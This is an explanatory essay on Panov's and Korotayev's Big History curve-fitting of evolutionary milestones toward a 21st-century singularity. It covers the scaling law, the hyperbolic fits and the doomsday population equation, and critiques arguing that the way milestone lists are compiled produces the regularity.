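# Panov and Korotayev's Big History case for a 21st-century singularity

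## What did Panov find, and what date did he get?

Big History is the study of cosmic, biological and human history as one continuous story. Its practitioners look for patterns across all of it, and several have reported acceleration, meaning that the major turning points, or milestones, get closer together toward the present. By one estimate, about 2.5 billion years passed between the origin of life and the crisis that oxygen caused among early microbes, but only 120 years passed between the arrival of mechanized industry and that of the information economy.

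In the early 2000s Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, listed 19 such milestones and found that the intervals between them shrink by a roughly constant factor. Intervals that shrink this way add up to a finite total, so the series converges on a date. Panov's date was 2004, give or take 15 years. Andrey Korotayev, of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, later fitted his own curve to Panov's list and got 2027. The two results are easy to confuse because they are based on nearly the same events, but the calculations differ.

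### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A mathematical singularity is a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks toward zero.

Exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, has no such point. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 50 years reaches 2 in year 50, 4 in year 100 and 8 in year 150, and it stays finite in every later year. Hyperbolic growth has the form $C/(t^* - t)$, where $t$ is the time, $t^*$ a fixed date and $C$ a constant. If $C$ is 100 and $t^*$ is year 100, the quantity also starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 50, but it reaches 4 in year 75, 8 halfway through year 87 and 16 before year 94. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and in year 100 the formula divides by zero.

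In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, Panov calls the singularity "only a mathematical artifact" because no real quantity becomes infinite. If the pattern behind it is real, the date is still informative, because the pattern could not continue past that point.

### From the search for aliens to the history of life

Panov works on cosmic rays at his university's Skobeltsyn Institute of Nuclear Physics. All Andorra's profile of him, *The formation of coherent quantum mechanics in curved space time*, also lists him as head of a center for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) at the Russian Academy of Sciences' astronomy council. He came to the milestones through SETI. If intelligent life is common and technology always develops as fast as it has on Earth, the Galaxy should be full of conspicuous civilizations, but astronomers see none. Panov hoped to use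 general laws of evolution to work out what an older civilization would look like. Earth provides the only record from which anyone can infer such laws.

Panov took much of his framework from Akop Nazaretyan, a psychologist by training who became a leading figure in Russian Big History. Panov (2019) recalls taking up SETI in 2002 and reading Nazaretyan's book on the crises of civilization in a memorial essay, *А. П. Назаретян и универсальная эволюция* ("A. P. Nazaretyan and Universal Evolution"). He writes that it was as if a veil had fallen from his eyes, and that he felt like a complete idiot for not having seen it all before.

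Panov first presented his calculations in November 2003, at a seminar of the State Astronomic Institute in Moscow, according to Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. The English paper that people usually cite, Panov (2005), *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, came out two years later in a space-science journal. It was about the origin of life, and set out to estimate how long chemistry must have run before it produced the first living things. Nobody could calculate that from first principles or measure it in a laboratory, so Panov proposed finding the rhythm of later evolution and extending it backward. The singularity date was a by-product of the same fit and takes up only a few lines.

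### The nineteen events

Panov calls his milestones "biospheric revolutions" or "phase transitions", using "biosphere" broadly to include human civilization. He numbers them from 0 to 18. Event 0 is the origin of life, 4 billion years ago. Event 1 is the oxygen crisis, when cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which poisoned the dominant microbes, and more complex cells took their place. The Cambrian explosion, the rise of the reptiles and the rise of the mammals follow. The first members of the human lineage appear at event 6 and the first stone tools at event 7.

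The list then turns to archaeology and history. Standardized stone tools and Neanderthal burials are separate events. Event 12 is the move from foraging to farming. Event 14 combines the first empires with the thinkers of the so-called Axial Age, among them Socrates and the Buddha. The last three are the first industrial revolution, which Panov puts at 1500 along with the printed book; the age of steam and electricity, from 1830; and the information revolution of 1950. Korotayev notes that in the Russian version Panov added an event for 1991, the collapse of the Communist bloc and the globalization of information.

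Panov took his biological dates from the fossil literature. For human history, he followed the periodizations of the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza, two Russian scholars who had each tried to treat a very long stretch of the past from a single point of view. To decide what counts as a revolution, he used signs that Nazaretyan had proposed, which are based on a theory of crisis.

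A living or social system sustains itself by working on its surroundings, but this work degrades them, so the system's success eventually causes a crisis. The system then either declines or moves to a more complex way of sustaining itself. Under Nazaretyan's rule of "surplus diversity", as Panov explains it, the new way comes from forms that already existed at the margins and had mattered little until then. The oxygen crisis fits this scheme very well.

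If an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, their extinction doesn't fit well with the idea that the great transitions had internal causes. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, argued that outside shocks cannot explain the transitions, because meteorites fell, volcanoes erupted and climates changed throughout four billion years, yet the transitions came as if on a schedule. This argument assumes that the schedule is real, which still needs to be proved.

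Panov writes that "there is no exact method to select biospheric revolutions" and offers his list as a hypothesis for discussion. He also warns that the dates are very approximate, but says each could be off by up to 30 percent of its distance from the present without harming the analysis.

### The scaling law

An ideal series of this kind obeys a short formula:

$$t_n = t^* - \frac{T}{\alpha^n}$$

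Here $n$ is the event's number, $t_n$ is its date, $t^*$ is the singularity date, and $T$ is the time from event 0 to $t^*$. The acceleration coefficient $\alpha$ is the factor by which each interval is shorter than the one before. Event $n$ lies $T/\alpha^n$ years before the singularity date, so each event is $\alpha$ times closer to that date than the previous event was.

Panov's value for $\alpha$ is about 2.67, so each phase takes up 1 − 1/2.67, or roughly 63 percent, of the time that was left when it began. The last event on his English list is in 1950, 54 years before 2004. The next transitions would fall around 1984, 1996 and 2001. The series "reaches" a singularity in 2004 in the sense that infinitely many more transitions would occur before then.

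Taking logarithms turns the formula into something easier to check against data:

$$\lg(t^* - t_n) = \lg T - n \lg \alpha$$

A graph of the base-10 logarithm of each event's distance to $t^*$ against the event's number should be a straight line that drops by $\lg 2.67$, or about 0.43, at every step. Panov calls the series "scale-invariant" because magnifying one stretch of it by the right factor reproduces another stretch.

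He also writes of an "exponential scale of time", which can mislead. The distances shrink exponentially with the event number, but the acceleration over calendar time is hyperbolic. If every phase uses up 63 percent of the time remaining, there are about $1.6/(t^* - t)$ transitions per year.

The last column below shows how well the formula works when $T$ is 4 billion years, $\alpha$ is 2.67 and $t^*$ is 2004.

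| No. | Event | Panov's date | Date from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago | 1.5 billion years ago |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 570 million years ago | 560 million years ago |
| 3 | Rise of reptiles | 235 million years ago | 210 million years ago |
| 4 | Rise of mammals | 66 million years ago | 79 million years ago |
| 6 | First of the human lineage | 4–5 million years ago | 11 million years ago |
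| 11 | Cave art, spears and snares | 40,000 years ago | 81,000 years ago |
| 12 | Farming | 12,000–9,000 years ago | 30,000 years ago |
| 13 | First states and writing | 4000–3000 BC | 9400 BC |
| 16 | Printing and manufacture | 1500 | about 1400 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | 1920 |

The first four dates are close, but from event 4 onward the formula puts every event too early, and it misses the date of farming by a factor of nearly three. Part of the error comes from forcing the line through event 0. Panov let all three quantities vary to find the best fit, and his estimate for the length of prebiological chemistry implies a fitted $T$ of about 3.3 billion years. That value moves event 18 to 1935, a better match, but leaves event 6 at about 9 million years ago, still twice its listed age and well outside the 30 percent that Panov allows for imprecise dating.

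Panov describes such departures as relatively small fluctuations around the line. They are small on a logarithmic graph, where a factor of two is a short distance on a scale that covers almost eight powers of ten. The formula gets the order of magnitude right from the first cells to the computer, which is remarkable if the list is sound, but it doesn't recover the dates.

The fit gave $\alpha = 2.67 \pm 0.15$ and $t^* = 2004 \pm 15$ years. Panov remarks that it is "funny" how close $\alpha$ is to *e* (about 2.718), but he builds nothing on it. Four billion years of evolution determine the slope of the line, but $t^*$ depends almost entirely on the most recent events. Moving $t^*$ from 2004 to 2019 changes the distance to the Cambrian explosion by about three parts in a hundred million, whereas the distance to 1950 grows from 54 years to 69.

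This paper does not give the year 2027, which falls outside its margin of error of 1989 to 2019. Korotayev also distinguishes 2027 from Panov's date in his own work. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev 2017) has a slide on what he calls the "Panov–Diakonov singularity", which gives the values 2.67 and 2004. Panov did later interpret the date more loosely, as a period covering roughly the first half of the century.

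### Earlier estimates

Panov credits three forerunners, two of whom had already put a number on the acceleration. Graeme Snooks, an Australian economist, proposed in 1996 that the pace of life speeds up by a factor of 3. He also offered an explanation, which Panov's formula lacks, that the outputs of one genetic or technological paradigm become the inputs of the next. Kapitza, in work on world population published the same year, put the factor at 2.5 to 3 for the human lineage. Diakonov gave no figure, but he had argued in 1994 that history since farming began was accelerating in a way that implied a "singularity of history" in the near future.

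Panov presents his result as a more precise confirmation of these estimates, and refers to the "Snooks-Panov Algorithm". His range for $\alpha$, 2.52 to 2.82, is within Kapitza's range and just below Snooks's figure. The agreement with Kapitza is weaker evidence than it first seems, because Panov drew the human half of his list partly from Kapitza's periodization.

### Six billion years of chemistry

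In his argument about the origin of life, Panov starts from the observation that more highly organized systems evolve faster. Chemical systems before life were less organized than any living thing, so they should have evolved more slowly. If chemical and biological evolution are one continuous process, Panov reasons, the chemical phase should lie on the same straight line, one step before event 0.

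He makes the estimate in two ways. The first phase of life, from its origin to the oxygen crisis, ran from 4 billion to 1.5 billion years ago, so it lasted 2.5 billion years. The phase before it should have been 2.67 times as long, which gives 6.7 billion years. Extending the fitted line directly gives 5.5 billion. Panov settles on 5 to 7 billion. Even if the date of the oxygen crisis is off by the full 30 percent, the first estimate stays between about 5.5 and 7.9 billion.

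By the dating that Panov uses, Earth had less than 0.2 billion years for prebiological chemistry, from 4.1 to 3.9 billion years ago, which was too short for such a slow process. When this brief phase is plotted with the later events, it bends the end of the line sharply down, an anomaly that Panov compares to a hockey stick. He resolves it by proposing that the chemistry took about 6 billion years on planets around stars much older than the Sun, and that life then reached Earth by panspermia, the transport of living matter through space. Adding those 6 billion years to the 4 billion since life appeared on Earth gives 10 billion, close to the age of the Galaxy's disk, where stars with enough heavy elements to have Earthlike planets are found.

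In *Prebiological Panspermia and the Hypothesis of the Self-consistent Galaxy Origin of Life*, Panov (2011) argues that if living things can cross between stars, simpler chemical systems should survive the trip more easily. The Galaxy's rotation would scatter them through almost the whole disk in about 200 million years. He supports this with a simulation of the spreading wave. In another version of the paper, the wave reaches 70 percent of the Galaxy in about 300 million years. Since that is far shorter than 6 billion years, no planet's chemistry could have developed in isolation. Whenever a better self-sustaining reaction arose somewhere, it would spread and displace its rivals, until life appeared almost at once on every suitable planet.

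Extending the line is the weak step in the argument. A hockey stick may just as well mean that the scaling law starts with life and doesn't apply to the chemistry before it. The geochemist Erik Galimov, whose theory of a single continuous process Panov borrows, thought privately that the chemical phase might have lasted only a few million years. Panov concedes that his estimate is a simple induction and should count as a hypothesis. A page earlier, he also wrote that the formula describes the data without explaining them, and that nobody can use it to seriously predict the far future or reconstruct the very distant past. That limit surely applies to his estimate of six billion years of unseen chemistry.

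The hypothesis is at least testable. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, a property called chirality, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. If Panov is right, life anywhere in the Galaxy under similar conditions should have the same chemical basis as life on Earth and use the same mirror-image forms.

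## How did Korotayev get 2027 and 2029?

Korotayev made the singularity date his main question, whereas for Panov it was a by-product. He published his calculation in the *Journal of Big History* in 2018, reprinted it in a 2020 book as *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, and updated it for a yearbook as *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). All three versions give the same results.

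Korotayev began with a chart by Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and Google engineer whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the idea of a coming singularity. Kurzweil printed several charts of milestones from the early Galaxy to the present. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Korotayev found another of these charts slightly more convincing but couldn't trace its data, so he used the one based on a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist in Geneva who had published every date.

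### The Modis–Kurzweil series

Modis (2024) writes in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that he condensed the list from thirteen data sets, one of them supplied by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. The list has 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang, so his version has 27. It runs from the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis places five years before 2000.

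Most entries group several events under one average date. One puts democracy, city-states, the Greeks and the Buddha at 2,437 years ago. Another combines the first primates with the asteroid that struck when the dinosaurs died out. Averaging puts the asteroid at about 55 million years ago, some 11 million years later than Panov's date for the same extinction.

The names of the events don't affect the calculation. In Modis's 2024 table, farming begins 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire appear 11,000 years ago. Korotayev swaps these dates, following Modis's original 2002 article, and regards the 19,200 figure for farming as a misprint. His fit is the same either way, because both dates stay on the list.

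### From intervals to a date

Korotayev first turns each interval into a rate, which he calls the macrodevelopment rate, by dividing one by the number of years to the next milestone. Modis puts the industrial revolution 225 years before 2000 and the cluster of modern physics, cars and airplanes 100 years before. The interval is 125 years, so the rate at the industrial revolution is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones per year. The final milestone has no successor and therefore no rate, which leaves 26 points.

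Korotayev credits this step to Panov, who had plotted the "frequency" of phase transitions in 2003. Modis had also used the reciprocal of the interval, as a measure of complexity, assuming that all his milestones were about equally important. Korotayev's rate relies on the same assumption, since it counts the origin of life and the internet each as one event.

The next step is to choose a trial singularity date $t^*$ and work out how many years before it each milestone fell. Korotayev then fits a power law to the points:

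$$y = \frac{C}{(t^* - t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $y$ is the macrodevelopment rate at time $t$, the constant $C$ sets the height of the curve, and the exponent $\beta$ sets how steeply it climbs. A different trial date shifts every point and gives a different best curve. Korotayev keeps the date that gives the closest fit by the method of least squares, which looks for the smallest total of squared errors. For the Modis–Kurzweil series he gets $t^* = 2029$, with

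$$y = \frac{2.054}{(2029 - t)^{1.003}}$$

The curve accounts for 99.89 percent of the variation in the points (R² = 0.9989). How much this means for points of this kind is a separate question. The exponent is so close to 1 that Korotayev drops it, which leaves the simple hyperbola $C/(t^* - t)$.

The fit is easier to judge with the rates converted back into years, so the last column below gives the interval calculated from the full formula.

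| Milestone | Years to the next one on the list | Years from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 2 billion | 2.1 billion |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 71 million | 108 million |
| First stone tools | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Farming | 6,100 | 5,500 |
| Writing and the first large states | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Industrial revolution | 125 | 126 |
| Modern physics, cars and airplanes | 50 | 64 |
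| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | 39 |

The largest error anywhere in the series is a factor of about 1.5, for the first mammals and dinosaurs.

In the formula, the rate rises tenfold each time the years left before the singularity fall to a tenth. With 2.054 rounded to 2, the rate in 1829, 200 years before the singularity date, is 2/200, or one milestone per century. Two thousand years before that date, in the year 29, the rate is one per millennium. Two billion years before it, the rate is one per billion years.

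The rate's growth also depends more strongly on its current value than it would under exponential growth. If a rate grows exponentially, doubling it doubles the speed at which it rises. On Korotayev's curve that speed is $y^2/C$, so doubling the rate quadruples the speed.

An exponential curve fits the same points poorly, with an R² of only 0.28, although Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential. Even at its peak in 2029, the best-fitting exponential gives only about one milestone every 140,000 years. An exponential does fit fairly well when the milestones are plotted by their number in the list, as Modis did, but Kurzweil plotted them against time.

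Korotayev finds the mistake puzzling because Kurzweil explains mathematical singularities correctly a few pages after the chart, and illustrates them with a hyperbola. If Kurzweil had fitted a hyperbola to his own milestones, he would have found a singularity date of 2029 instead of the 2045 given in his book.

### Why Panov's list gives 2027

Korotayev applied the same procedure to the Panov series and got a singularity date of 2027:

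$$y = \frac{1.886}{(2027 - t)^{1.01}}$$

The R² is 0.9991. Panov had got 2004 from nearly the same events, mainly because he fitted each event's distance from the singularity date to its number in the list. With that method, one missing or extra event shifts the number of every later event. Each of Korotayev's points depends only on an event's date and the gap to the next event, so adding or removing an event affects only the points next to it.

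The input dates also differ. Korotayev used the dates in Panov's Russian paper and took the midpoint where Panov gives a range. This puts the age of steam and electricity at 1835, for example, while the English paper has 1830. Most of the other differences are in much older dates and can hardly affect $t^*$.

The Russian list also has the extra event in 1991. Korotayev doesn't plot it as a point, but he needs it to calculate a rate for the information revolution of 1950, which would otherwise have no successor. The gap from 1950 to 1991 is 41 years, and his curve gives 43. If the singularity date were 2004 and the other constants stayed the same, the curve would give only 30. The long gap after 1950 therefore favors a later date. But it can't be the whole explanation, because by Korotayev's account Panov's series also ended in 1991, yet he got 2004.

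### Two lists, one curve

Korotayev admits that he seriously doubted these calculations when he first saw them, and he still has many complaints about how Panov and Modis chose, described and dated their milestones. He took the calculations seriously only after fitting an equation to each list himself. He had expected the two equations to be alike, but not "SO SIMILAR" (his capitals).

The match impressed Korotayev because the two lists were compiled independently. Panov worked in Moscow and Modis in Geneva, and neither knew that the other was compiling a list. Panov first read Modis's 2002 article in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. The versions that Korotayev compared cite no sources in common. Modis relied on English-language books, encyclopedias and websites, whereas 27 of the 30 works that Panov cites are in Russian, nine of them translations. For his English paper, Panov added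 articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also consulted. Korotayev used the Russian version partly to avoid this overlap.

The two lists differ a good deal. Modis and Kurzweil have 27 events, and Panov has 20. Only the origin of life has the same name and date in both. Both have an event in 1950, but Panov's is the shift to an information economy, while Modis's is a cluster that includes the structure of DNA, the Second World War and Sputnik. The lists overlap least between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven. Panov's list lacks Modis's first flowering plants and first orangutan but includes standardized stone tools, which Modis leaves out.

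All this makes copying very unlikely, but the lists still aren't independent measurements of the past, because both men drew on the same general scientific picture of it.

Korotayev was struck more by the exponents, 1.003 and 1.01, than by the two-year gap between the dates. An exponent of exactly 1 means that each interval takes up a fixed share of the time left before $t^*$, which restates Panov's scaling law. Finding it in Panov's list was therefore no surprise. The new result is that Modis's list, which has different events and more of them, has almost the same property.

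Korotayev also had earlier reasons to expect a hyperbola. He and the biologist Alexander Markov had found a hyperbolic trend in the diversity of marine life over the past half-billion years, and he had spent years modeling the growth of the human population, a much better-known case.

### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed that a larger human population may be better at keeping its members alive and fed, because people can communicate and form coalitions against nature. Biologists had usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, because more individuals compete for the same food. If growth per head instead rises with population size, the population follows a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date.

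They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve by least squares:

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people. The typical deviation was about 7 percent, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years. The year 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, November 13, 2026, which gave the paper its full title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The authors also calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

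Korotayev rounds the exponent to 1 and the date to 2027, and adjusts the constant. In his version, world population in millions is $215{,}000/(2027 - t)$, which gives 408 million for 1500 and 3.8 billion for 1970. This formula fits the estimates from 1000 to 1970 with an R² of 0.996, though population stopped following the curve soon afterward.

This is the same formula as for the milestones, but it describes a different kind of quantity, as Korotayev himself points out. For population, the hyperbola gives the level, meaning the number of people alive. For milestones, it gives the rate at which new ones arrive. The number of milestones so far, which Korotayev treats as an index of complexity and calls $n$, grows much more slowly:

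$$n = A - C \ln(2027 - t)$$

where $A$ is a constant. Between 1827 and 1927, the time left before 2027 fell from 200 years to 100. On these curves, the population doubled and the number of people added per year quadrupled. The milestone rate doubled too, but the number of milestones rose by only about 1.3. So the question is why the *rate* of milestones should behave like the *size* of the population.

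### Fomin's bridge

Alexey Fomin, who helped Korotayev with the calculations, offers an answer for human history. He built on Kapitza's 1996 observation, summarized in Korotayev (2022), that the population grew by about the same factor between each revolution and the next. Fomin puts that factor at about 2.8.

If the population grows hyperbolically and a milestone arrives each time it multiplies by $\alpha$, the milestone rate is proportional to the population. For example, when $\alpha = 3$, a milestone arrives with each tripling of the population. Each tripling takes a third as long as the one before, so the intervals between milestones shrink by a factor of three. The milestone rate is one divided by the interval, so it triples along with the population.

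Korotayev also gives the argument in symbols. If each milestone goes with an $\alpha$-fold increase in population, then $N = k\alpha^n$, where $k$ is a constant. Setting this equal to the population hyperbola, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \frac{1}{\ln \alpha} \cdot \frac{1}{2027 - t}$$

This has the same form as the curve Korotayev fitted to the Panov series, but the constant differs. Panov's $\alpha$ of 2.67 makes $1/\ln \alpha$ about 1.02, whereas Korotayev's fit gave 1.886. Much of the gap arises because Korotayev assigns each rate to the start of its interval. Fomin found that assigning it to the middle brings the constant closer to 1 than to 2.

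The proportionality has a plausible mechanism. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that more people means more potential inventors, and that an invention costs the same however many people use it. Technology should then advance at a pace proportional to population, and many of the human milestones are technological. Korotayev tested this by comparing Kremer's population estimates with the milestone rate in the Panov series, and found a correlation of 0.997.

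That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Korotayev had already fitted both quantities with hyperbolas that have the same singularity date, and any two quantities that closely follow such curves will be almost perfectly correlated. A separate list of technological turning points by Leonid Grinin, a frequent coauthor of Korotayev's, gives a correlation of 0.992. Grinin's list has nearly twice as many events as Panov's for the period since farming began, and its $\alpha$ is only about 1.65. The proportionality may hold in both lists, but the value of $\alpha$ evidently depends on how finely the compiler divides history.

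The argument also covers only the last few events in a long series, because human population growth can't explain why the Cambrian explosion lies on the same curve as the steam engine.

### How much the matching dates mean

If the milestone rate is proportional to population, the two must share a singularity date, so Fomin's argument gives some reason to expect Panov's list to agree with von Foerster's equation. Korotayev believes the shared form of the curves reflects a real pattern, but he is much more careful about the shared date. In a note he says he "would not take too seriously" such similar dates from different series fitted in different years, and he sees a very high degree of coincidence in them.

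The margins of error support his caution. Von Foerster and colleagues gave a margin of 5.5 years and Panov gave one of 15, while Korotayev gives none for 2027 or 2029. Other series produce earlier dates. Korotayev's earlier fit to estimates of world economic output gave 2005, and Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, calculated 1981 from his own list.

Korotayev has since endorsed a much bolder interpretation. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one because those years coincide with the dates of the evolutionary singularity. They are treating as evidence the kind of agreement that Korotayev had warned against taking too seriously.

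## Do the fits show a law of history, or how the lists were made?

Korotayev takes his two fits as evidence that evolution on Earth has followed a strict and very simple regularity for billions of years. The exponents are within about 1 percent of 1 and the R² values are about 0.999, but both are less informative than they look, mostly for algebraic reasons.

### The exponent and the constant

In Panov's scaling law, event $n$ lies $T/\alpha^n$ years before the singularity date. Subtracting the next event's distance, $T/\alpha^{n+1}$, gives the interval between them:

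$$t_{n+1} - t_n = \frac{T}{\alpha^n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) = (t^* - t_n)\,\frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha}$$

Korotayev's macrodevelopment rate is one divided by this interval:

$$y = \frac{\alpha/(\alpha - 1)}{t^* - t_n}$$

This is his hyperbola, with an exponent of exactly 1. Any list whose dates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, counting back from $t^*$, will produce it, whatever the events are. An exponent near 1 does rule out a steady rise or fall in the share of the remaining time that each interval takes up.

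The constant $C$ equals $\alpha/(\alpha - 1)$, so it depends mostly on how finely the compiler divides the past. When $\alpha$ is 2.67, $C$ is about 1.6. If Panov had added an event at the logarithmic midpoint of every gap, $\alpha$ would have dropped to about 1.63 and $C$ would have risen to 2.6, but the exponent and the singularity date would have stayed the same.

### How much an R² of 0.999 means

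Korotayev's R² measures the fit between the logarithm of the rate and the logarithm of the time left before $t^*$. These quantities aren't independent, because the rate is calculated from the interval to the next milestone and the time left includes that interval. The wide range of the data also raises R². In Panov's list, the time left falls from 4 billion years to 77 years, or by more than seven orders of magnitude.

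A useful comparison is a list with no regularity except that its events thicken toward the present. The following estimate is this report's own. Scatter about as many dates as Panov has, over the same range, at random on a logarithmic scale. At that density, each interval is equally likely to take up any share of the time left, from 0 to 100 percent. The natural logarithm of such a share has a variance of 1, which is the scatter of the rates around the line. The natural logarithm of the time left covers about 17.8 units, and values spread evenly over that span have a variance of 17.8²/12, or about 26. The expected R² is therefore

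$$R^2 \approx \frac{26}{26 + 1} \approx 0.96$$

Random dates would already give an R² of 0.96, leaving 4 percent of the variation unexplained. Panov's list leaves only about 0.1 percent unexplained, so its events are clearly more evenly spaced than random dates would be.

The spacing is still fairly loose. If $t^*$ is 2027, the gap from the use of fire to standardized stone tools covers 38 percent of the time left until $t^*$, while the gap from the spread of the early apes to the first members of the human lineage covers 80 percent. A fit can have an R² of 0.9991 even when one interval takes up twice the share of another.

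The evenness needs an explanation, though. It could come from a law of evolution, or from the way people choose events.

### How Modis made his milestones

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wanted. Lanier sketched a rival series of moral advances, including American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle and gay rights. The intervals between them shrink toward a singularity in about 1969, which didn't happen, and Lanier recalls that people were quite depressed about it.

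Kurzweil responded in his 2005 book by using milestones that other people had chosen. Modis had already tried the same. He had first fitted a curve to 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice could be biased. He therefore gathered his 13 lists, which have 302 dates in all, for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis 2002).

Modis then reduced 302 dates to a single series. He sorted them into time bins that widen geometrically going back in time, choosing the bins so that each would contain one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster became a "canonical" milestone. He later used the same method in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis 2025) to reduce 128 dates to 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI.

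This matters a great deal for Korotayev's fit, because if each bin is a constant factor wider than the next and yields one milestone, the milestones will almost inevitably be roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. By the same rough arithmetic as before, placing one date at random in each bin would raise R² from 0.96 to about 0.99. Averaging the dates in a cluster would probably raise it further, by pulling milestones toward the middle of their bins. Modis says his choice of bins wasn't arbitrary, because he saw the clusters when he plotted the dates on ordinary scales with bins of different sizes. The clusters may well be real, but his procedure builds in much of the regularity that Korotayev later found.

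### The quality of the data

Modis acknowledged in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis 2006), his review of Kurzweil's book, that he had tried to find independent lists but "did not succeed very well". Paul Boyer's list came without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, heavily influenced by the other twelve lists. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil counted the average of 13 of the lists as another list, and then claimed 15 independent sources.

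The singularity date depends most on the most recent milestones, which have the weakest support. Of the twelve outside lists, only Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar reached the 20th century, and Modis thought its format distorted the dates. He included his own list partly to fill that gap. Some of the peaks in the last hundred years contain only one entry each.

The newer list relies on Sagan, Boyer, a set that Modis compiled with a colleague, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. Four scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, reviewed the list and suggested one or two additions each. They could catch omissions, but they didn't compile lists independently. As a useful check, Modis repeated the fit with only the 56 events that appeared at least twice in his sources, and the result hardly changed. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis 2026), he calls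 the approach "necessarily approximate" and intends it mainly as a heuristic.

Modis also published the raw lists from 2002. They allow a simple test because most of the people who compiled them weren't trying to measure acceleration. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* list has nine events from the arrival of plants on land, 420 million years ago, to the extinction of the dinosaurs. The first four gaps between events average 35 million years and the last four average 54 million. If the events followed a hyperbola, the gaps would have shrunk by about 40 percent. Modis noted that from about 800 million to 20 million years ago, important events came at a "rather constant rate".

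Sagan's list shows even more clearly how it was made. He compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, so that a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. From 570 million to 41 million years ago, his events come almost exactly one calendar day apart. Over the last 4,800 years, they come about one calendar second apart. Modis suspected that Sagan was filling in the calendar slot by slot, and the dates support this.

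Over the full range of these lists, events get closer together toward the present, with the gaps shrinking from billions of years to centuries. Modis also found that the 13 sets agreed fairly well with one another after he adjusted for their different lengths. The broad acceleration doesn't depend on one person's choices. But a smooth acceleration is hard to find in the lists until someone has selected and grouped the events.

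### Does the past only seem slower?

Compilers could also produce even spacing unintentionally. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber listed events from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the personal computer. Each interval is half as long as the one before, and the series converges on 2040. He then asked whether such lists "just reflect the human way of allocating memory space to past events".

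He proposed that people, and the history books of their societies, give equal space to stretches of time that double in length going back. The period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as many pages as the period from four to eight. If so, each doubling contributes the same number of memorable events. The events are then evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which produces a hyperbola with its singularity near the year the list was written.

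Schmidhuber illustrated this with imaginary historians in 1525. They might have picked Western printing in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 96 years, and history converges in 1540. Schmidhuber also said that he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see 2040, which may have led him to notice some patterns and ignore others.

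Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in The Technium, his online book in progress, that any graph with logarithmic scales on both axes will show a singularity at time zero, which is always now. The blogger Kevin Drum had noticed the same problem in Kurzweil's chart, in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005). Extended to the present, the line seemed to make the singularity imminent instead of 40 years away. Kurzweil replied that extending such a plot isn't valid, and that the time axis has to be linear.

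The simplest form of this objection doesn't apply to Korotayev's method, because he doesn't count back from the present. He estimates $t^*$ from the data and gets a date about 25 years after Panov and Modis compiled their lists. Schmidhuber's rule would put it at about 2002. Panov's own date of 2004 fits the rule almost perfectly, since he first presented it in November 2003, but Korotayev's dates of 2027 and 2029 don't. Both lists have only one event after 1950, fewer than the rule predicts, perhaps because compilers hesitate to call recent events milestones. The memory account explains the general shape of the lists better than it explains the exact dates.

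It also weakens the argument from independent sources. Nazaretyan, for example, stressed that Australian, Russian and American researchers had made their calculations independently. But working separately protects only against errors that the compilers don't share. Panov and Modis both looked back from the first years of the 21st century. If people generally remember more of the recent past, their lists should converge on similar dates whether or not evolution follows a law.

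Modis has raised this doubt about his own list. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis 2012), he recalled a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years. He wrote that the fading of older events "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". He later said that the book's editor had vehemently objected to including this passage.

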